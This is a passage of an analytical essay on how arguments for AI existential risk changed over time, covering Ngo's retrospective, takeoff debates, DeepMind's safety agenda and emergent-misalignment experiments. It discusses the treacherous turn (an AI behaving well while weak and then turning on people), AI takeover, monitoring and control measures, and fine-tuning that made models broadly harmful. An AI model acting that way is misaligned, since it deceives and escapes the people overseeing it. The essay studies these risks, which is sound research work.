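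Bayes' theorem helps to settle the disagreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone is 80% confident that the field matters. Suppose also that shifts like these are 60% likely if it matters and 80% likely if it does not. After learning of the shifts, their confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 75%.

In this example, the shifts are what one would expect from an important field, but they still lower confidence. So Dai's test leaves out how likely the shifts would be if the field did not matter. The change in confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is 60% divided by 80%. If the shifts were 60% likely either way, confidence would stay at 80%. If they were only 40% likely in a field that did not matter, confidence would rise to about 86%. This last case is possible because a group that held its belief for purely social reasons might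 never criticise its founding arguments.

But the same evidence should count only once, so someone who had followed the field for years and had already accounted for its shifts would learn nothing from Ngo's list. Dai first thought Ngo meant that people who had not yet accounted for the shifts should lose confidence once they did. He agreed that the update made sense once he understood that Ngo was describing his own surprise at finding more shifts than he had expected.

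### Which conclusions need a sudden jump?

The likelihood ratio depends on what the older arguments lost and why. Adamczewski addressed the first of these questions for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most detailed statement of the classic case. He identified three steps that rely on a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in the capabilities of one AI system:

- A single AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. Without a jump, it would have rivals of similar ability.
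- People could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Without a jump, weaker systems would fail first, and developers could learn from their failures.
- An AI would probably make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it was weak and turning on people once it was strong. Without a jump, some AIs would presumably attempt deception before they were good at it, and people would catch them.

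Dropping the assumption of a discontinuity therefore removes much of the support for Bostrom's conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Grace argued instead that humans could lose control gradually. Shah wrote in his summary that this requires only a gap between AIs and humans, whereas a decisive advantage requires a large gap between the best AI and the next best. But Adamczewski found that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail, and that those about problems other than alignment, such as war between great powers, rarely concerned existential risks.

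Gradual progress may also provide less protection than the list suggests. Shah expected people to cope, but mostly because of a general faith in humanity. Early misalignment might be obvious yet hard to fix, and companies might keep using an AI that was aligned enough to be useful. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a continuous but fast one, which people often confuse. If a continuous takeoff lasted only a few months, developers might have little more time to learn from failures than after a jump. One of Adamczewski's readers had high confidence only that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough.

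### Who changed?

Another of Adamczewski's readers suggested that the community's boundaries had changed, rather than its members' views. Surely some people in 2010 thought the main risk was that bad people would use AI, but the community did not yet count them as members. If so, the community's reasons could change without anyone replacing a failed argument to protect a conclusion. The reader added that the old and new concerns do not divide neatly by takeoff speed. The early worry that an AI's values might change as it modified itself has nothing to do with sudden growth, while the more recent worry about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

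Garfinkel thought views really had changed. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a Q&A on the EA Forum, he recalled that within about three years people had become less confident in sudden progress and very short timelines, and had developed more diverse concerns. He did not believe new evidence could explain all of this, because people could have published many of the arguments for continuous progress more than a decade earlier, and some had. He suspected that the community had deferred too much to prominent members and criticised the classic arguments too little, though he remained confused about what had happened.

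In reply, one participant said that most people he knew had kept roughly the same views, and that the change came from younger researchers, who tended to come from machine learning and agree with Christiano. Shah corrected the claim about backgrounds, saying that he had been studying programming languages and that neither Christiano nor another researcher, Adam Gleave, had started in machine learning. They had chosen it because they thought it was the more promising approach.

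Newcomers with new arguments are weak evidence that the field's conclusion is right. People who reject the old arguments and find no new ones will mostly leave the field, so the ones who stay will tend to have new arguments even if the conclusion is wrong.

Yudkowsky describes both a change of mind and a change of emphasis. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that the deep learning revolution had influenced him a lot, but Christiano's arguments had not. He said he had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement because it was his most powerful reply to Hanson, and had failed to consider that AI might advance quickly in a more boring way, through sheer computing power. He maintained that his argument had always been about how much further AI could go after reaching human level, not how it would get there. He thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied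 that the argument was incorrect because it also assumed that nothing else would make its subject less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

### The four shifts in 2026

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) concludes that Christiano was right on two points: takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted, and AI developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, as the idea of prosaic AGI implied. The second and third shifts on Ngo's list were therefore largely in the right direction, although Ngo does not think Christiano found a defensible research strategy to go with his predictions.

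Interest in recursive self-improvement, however, has since revived. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In a recurring test of how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design its successor by itself, but might be able to sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It warned that the rare misalignment in current models could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

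Other organisations share the concern. In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published in November, accuses Anthropic of rushing towards the self-improvement it warns about. Ngo notes that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software explosively without needing more hardware, though Ngo himself does not expect one.

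This is only partly a return to the original argument, which concerned a single "seed AI" that improves itself. Anthropic instead describes a company that automates its research one task at a time, and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. That fits both Christiano's view that self-improvement would ramp up continuously and Yudkowsky's claim that it would matter most after AI had become very capable by other means.

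The greater concern about target loading has also lasted, and a debate about language models helps explain why. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment is easier, since GPT-4 seemed to follow human directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would say, and that predicting people's preferences is different from sharing them. If he is right, progress on describing human values does nothing to solve the target loading problem. The criticism of coherence theorems has also held up, and Ngo's later argument does not use them.

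### Motivated reasoning or learning?

People who were only protecting a conclusion would tend to find new reasons after critics had damaged the old ones, without changing their confidence. If they were learning, both their reasons and their confidence would change in response to evidence, and some of the new reasons would lead to successful predictions.

The shift towards prosaic AGI looks most like learning. Christiano described the idea years before ChatGPT, and it came true. An argument that someone adopts merely to save a conclusion isn't especially likely to predict the future. Garfinkel also remembered the community becoming less pessimistic as it lost faith in a sudden jump. The renewed interest in self-improvement followed visible progress in automating AI research.

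The community also responded to events in a way Ngo's list did not anticipate. *From paperclips to bombs* sorted 884 LessWrong posts into those about abstract risks, such as an unaligned superintelligence, and those about tangible ones, such as people using current models to make malware. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. Most people who posted wrote about both kinds, which suggests that the emphasis changed more than the membership did. The true shift may be smaller, because the study classified posts by their similarity to sample sentences, and at least one of the tangible samples mentioned ChatGPT by name, which posts from before its release could hardly match as well.

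The evidence for motivated reasoning is strongest for the early period. If the arguments against a sudden jump were available a decade before people accepted them, the community probably believed the classic case too readily. That is a reason to trust its judgement less, but it does not refute the newer arguments, which people can check for themselves.

Companies also have commercial reasons to present their products as powerful enough to be dangerous. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's report alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs". But Anthropic itself warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's harshest critics, who have no reason to promote its products, also believe that self-improving AI is dangerous. In his 2026 retrospective, Ngo accuses people in the field of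 motivated reasoning in how they justified work that made AI more capable, not in their belief that AI is dangerous.

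## From an argument to a choice of research

At the end of his 2019 post, Ngo writes that the AI safety community is still confused about the problem it faces. To address this, he wants more publicly available writing that explains the field's fundamental ideas, and he thinks people without a technical background could do much of it. He also wants more descriptions of deployment scenarios (how people will use advanced AI), each with a threat model that specifies how harm would occur. He says it would be valuable for researchers to highlight which problem their agenda addresses and which assumptions it needs to succeed.

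This advice is modest, since a researcher can follow all of it without saying what would make them change course, a demand Ngo added only in 2026. But it addresses a real gap, because an argument that a danger is serious does not show whether a particular project would reduce it. Suppose one danger carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a project would remove a thousandth of that risk. Another danger carries a 2% risk, and a different project would remove a twentieth of it. The first project lowers the total risk by 0.02 percentage points and the second by 0.1, five times as much.

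### Large effects and leverage

Garfinkel raised this problem for the weak argument from large impacts. He said that someone who wants to improve the long-term future needs leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and whose outcome will persist in a foreseeably good or bad form. Someone facing the industrial revolution in 1780 probably had very little leverage, and it is just as hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in the history of electricity, steel or the wheel.

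He then considered whether work on particular dangers could make a large difference. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but even a mid-sized war might not change the long-term future. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past choices, apart from those around major religions, have lasted even for centuries. It is also hard to know what to make permanent while everything else is changing. He still favoured work on AI because there were at least plausible ways to help and, by his estimate, fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on its technical safety or governance with a focus on the very long term.

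Ngo replies that a faster transition would make AI easier to influence. This still holds given the slower takeoff of recent years, because even a transition lasting a few decades would be quick compared with the industrial revolution. But a faster transition also leaves less time to work out what to do with that influence.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar point in comments on the draft of Ngo's 2020 report, and Ngo later published the comments. MacAskill distinguished two claims. Claim 1 is that, if technology keeps progressing, history will at some point consist mainly of what AI systems do, and the result will probably not be what the reader wants. Claim 2 adds that this will happen within our lifetimes and quickly, that we can affect it in very long-lasting ways, and that the right response is to give AIs the same goals as their designers. The classic form of claim 2 also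 includes the prediction that a single AI will end up with more power than all other agents combined. MacAskill found claim 1 fairly uncontroversial and every addition in claim 2 highly controversial. He worried that Ngo was defending claim 1, when people choosing between causes need a defense of claim 2.

Ngo agreed that he was defending claim 1, but thought many people would reject it. For example, some expect humans to keep enough power over AIs, and others expect that giving AIs the right goals will be easy. On claim 2, he left the question of timing to the funder Open Philanthropy and did not think his argument depended much on whether takeoff lasted a month or a decade. He conceded that he should argue that people can make a lasting difference. That argument would have to show that changing the first AGIs' goals is feasible and that the change would matter in the long term.

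MacAskill answered that this depends on how the transition goes. If one AI quickly takes control, its initial goals matter enormously. If many generations of AIs gradually come to dominate the economy, the effects of changing the early ones are much harder to predict. Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump therefore made Ngo's argument for danger more robust but weakened his case for leverage. A slower transition does let people learn from early systems and correct their mistakes, but this is a different kind of influence from setting the goals of the AI that takes over.

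Uncertainty about the argument is not a reason to do nothing. In the 2020 report, Ngo borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we received a message that aliens would land within a century, we should prepare seriously, even if we doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile. The analogy persuasively supports preparing, but it doesn't show which preparations to make. In 2020, Ngo himself chose to examine the arguments. He considered this more valuable and more neglected than technical safety research, and left full-time technical work for a PhD.

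### Saying which risks the work addresses

Adamczewski, whose essay traced the shift in arguments for AI risk, also asked researchers to say which risks motivate them. He thought the answers would help people choose strategies and allocate money, and would prevent misunderstandings with sceptics. Shah replied that he was moved most by the argument that AI will have a large impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact positive. He considered gradual failures of alignment a particularly important part of this. He said he knew less about the other risks Adamczewski discussed, such as misuse and war, and that his work did not really address any of them.

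So the argument that motivated Shah was much broader than his research. This isn't inconsistent, but a donor worried mainly about war could easily have shared his motive and funded work that did nothing about war.

Six years later, Shah was the first author of an agenda that does much of what Ngo had asked for. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. For illustration, they consider an AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

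- **Misuse:** a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm results from interactions among many people, organisations or AIs, and changing one person's behaviour or one AI would not have prevented it.

The agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. They exclude structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to create. Hardly any of Ngo's arguments falls wholly within this scope.

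| Ngo's argument | Inside the agenda | Outside the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximisers are dangerous | Misaligned AIs that escape human control | Superintelligence and sudden jumps in capability |
| 2. Target loading problem | Training AIs to behave well in unfamiliar situations | Goals that drift as an AI learns during use |
| 3. Prosaic alignment problem | Overseeing work that people cannot judge unaided | Competition between developers |
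| 4. Human safety problem | Correcting overseers' systematic biases, if necessary | Whether anyone's values can be trusted with great power |
| 5. Misuse and vulnerabilities | Users who defy the developer | Developers who misuse their own AI, and accidents |

The argument from large impacts is missing from the table because its weak version isn't about a specific problem and its strong version overlaps with the first three rows. The last row is the most worrying because the agenda defines misuse as acting against the developer's intent, so it does not cover a company or government that builds an AGI to entrench itself.

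### Assumptions that could fail

Shah and colleagues also state five assumptions and explain how each shapes their plan. They expect AI to keep improving beyond human level, so they do not rely on human overseers alone. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. They are uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current systems. They also think automated research might greatly accelerate progress, in which case AIs may have to do some of the safety work.

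Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep using the current approach, which relies on learning and search with ever more computation and data. They describe two ways this could prove wrong. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will matter less, but so will the risk. If a new approach replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to start again. This is the kind of statement Ngo wanted, because a reader who expects a new approach can see that the agenda is not a plan for that future.

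Shah and colleagues' plan depends most on the assumption that progress will be continuous, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in capability. This allows them to test their methods as they go and to postpone work on superintelligence. But they place no limit on how quickly computing power and research effort might grow. If AIs automate research, progress could be continuous and still be too fast for people to study. Shah and colleagues therefore propose automating safety research as well. They expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they admit that the longer-term balance is hard to predict. The case for postponing work on superintelligence therefore depends on safety research keeping pace, which is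 the part of the plan with the least evidence.

A research agenda may state its problem and assumptions but not the side effects of the research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can make misuse easier. They recommend methods that avoid this trade-off, including governance and "AI control", which limits the damage an AI can do even if it is misaligned. DeepMind's agenda, by Shah and colleagues, includes control in the form of monitoring and restricted access. It leaves out governance, though they call governance at least as important as the technical work.

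### One experiment and one concept

Ngo's advice applies to individual papers too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another team, the models then wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but also began to behave toxically and harmfully on general prompts. Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and no such effects when they trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

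The most informative part of the design is the comparison with educational code, which suggests that insecure code alone does not cause the broader change, and that the models had learned something about the apparent intention behind the code.

This result supports the target loading problem's (2) premise about how networks extrapolate from a finite set of training cases, with two qualifications. First, Ngo's argument concerns developers who know exactly what they want and still fail to get it, whereas Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on bad examples. Second, Ngo worried that networks would extrapolate in ways no human would, but people can at least recognise the leap from quiet sabotage to general malice, since they make similar inferences about each other's character. The experiment did not test whether AIs will have long-term goals or be able to take control, so it does not establish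 the maximiser argument (1) or the second species argument as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 work on gradual disempowerment concerns a different danger, in which people lose control passively, without any AI having to seize it. The work is mainly relevant to the prosaic alignment problem (3) and to the premise that humans will lose the ability to direct a world in which AIs are the dominant economic actors. It also makes the weak argument from large impacts (6.1) more specific by describing one way a large impact could be bad. It does not settle whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend, and the danger it describes does not depend on anyone using AI maliciously.

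Shah and colleagues classify gradual disempowerment as a structural risk, which by their definition means that aligning one more system would not prevent it, and they exclude it from their agenda. DeepMind's plan could therefore succeed completely without reducing this danger. A reader would not learn this from a label such as "AI safety research".

### Ngo's 2026 retrospective

By 2026, Ngo no longer trusted such labels. In *What just happened?* he argues that people who called themselves alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable, and that they often justified this by their marginal impact, the difference their own work would make given what others were doing. He thinks such arguments are very easy to rationalise, because the future could go many ways and a person can concentrate on the ones in which the job they already want helps.

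His main example is the "overhang". If AI developers leave some resource unused, such as cheap hardware, someone might later exploit it all at once and cause a dangerous jump. Some people concluded that it was safer to use up the easy gains early. The argument works only if something else stays scarce and slows later progress. But people in AI safety used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else was the bottleneck. Many of them now take seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity. Ngo argues that if one is near, the work they justified by the hardware overhang has brought it closer.

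Other cases show how the label "alignment research" lost its meaning. OpenAI's WebGPT, which could browse the internet, attracted alignment researchers partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment directly. Ngo replies that its researchers were inventing an assistant so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and that this assistant became the predecessor of Claude. He makes the same complaint about automating alignment research, because a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at making AI more capable.

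Ngo still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important. But he no longer uses "alignment research" as a rallying cry, because no widely used definition of it picks out work that is reliably good for the world. This reveals a weakness in his 2019 advice, since the WebGPT researchers could have named their problem, honesty, and stated their assumptions, and still have helped to start a race.

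Ngo now proposes rules for people as well as for agendas. People should be as suspicious of claims about marginal impact as they would be of an investor who admits that the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. They should choose as if they were also choosing for many others. For complicated decisions, they should state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. They should acknowledge when events disprove a crux, and say publicly when their cruxes change.

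Ngo wants individuals to do this, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. DeepMind's agenda, which has thirty authors, would presumably not satisfy him. He thinks that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. Ngo's own standard is that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. That standard is harder to test than the crux he wanted from Amodei. One reader pointed out that people who all value integrity may disagree about what it requires, and can choose whichever interpretation suits them.

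### Was there a better option?

Readers of the retrospective disputed how much the community could have done differently. One suggested that the community advanced capabilities more than alignment because capabilities were much easier to advance, and because any warning about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. Another asked how the balance between capabilities and alignment would have looked if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. A third thought the world was better off with a leading AI company that worried about AI takeover than with whichever company would otherwise have led.

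Ngo replies that he is not confident that faster progress was bad for the world. He objects that the community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did the opposite and kept asking for trust. This is a reasonable reply to the question of what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can settle. It also partly answers the point about difficulty. If capabilities were so much easier to advance, people had a strong reason to doubt any plan that depended on advancing alignment faster, and those following such a plan should have said so.

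A reply post, *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, doubts that the community could have enforced a better plan. Its author notes that in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of AI capabilities, and that a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. So if the three most safety-conscious companies had promised not to race, the promise would soon have had to include their rivals. The companies had also made commitments that took effect under incompatible conditions. OpenAI's charter, for example, promised to stop competing with a responsible project that was close to AGI, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The author would have preferred shared thresholds on an independently run set of tests.

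Dai thought Ngo was too kind to the field's founders. In his view, humans in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy, including those at MIRI, where much of the early research took place. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo questioned whether this was still the plan in 2016, and argued that the plan would at least fail gracefully, since MIRI first had to solve the theory of how agents work. As evidence that the plan still stood, Dai cited the lack of any clear retraction and a former employee's recollection, though he added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI.

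If Dai is right, honesty about cruxes will not be enough, because people can sincerely state a belief that is badly wrong. The rule would still help critics like him, who could at least see which belief to dispute. Ngo now works on the theory of agents and acknowledges that readers could see his praise for it as self-interested. When a reader objected that deep scientific insight might accelerate AI as much as engineering does, Ngo called the point important and said he still had to address it.

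Jan Kulveit, who works on gradual disempowerment, doubted that most people could live by Ngo's standards for long. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to write them up. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit expects that people under such pressure will usually change their beliefs to fit their incentives, without noticing. Ngo replied that he mainly hopes to influence a few leaders, and that communities which reward restraint will be more effective in the long run.

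The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team came closest to doing what Ngo asks. He listed conditions that each generation of AI would have to meet for his approach to work, including not successfully taking over. Ngo objected that developers have no reliable way to tell how close an AI is to a takeover, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed. Such a crux is honest and clear, but it is of little use unless people can find out that it is false in time to change course.
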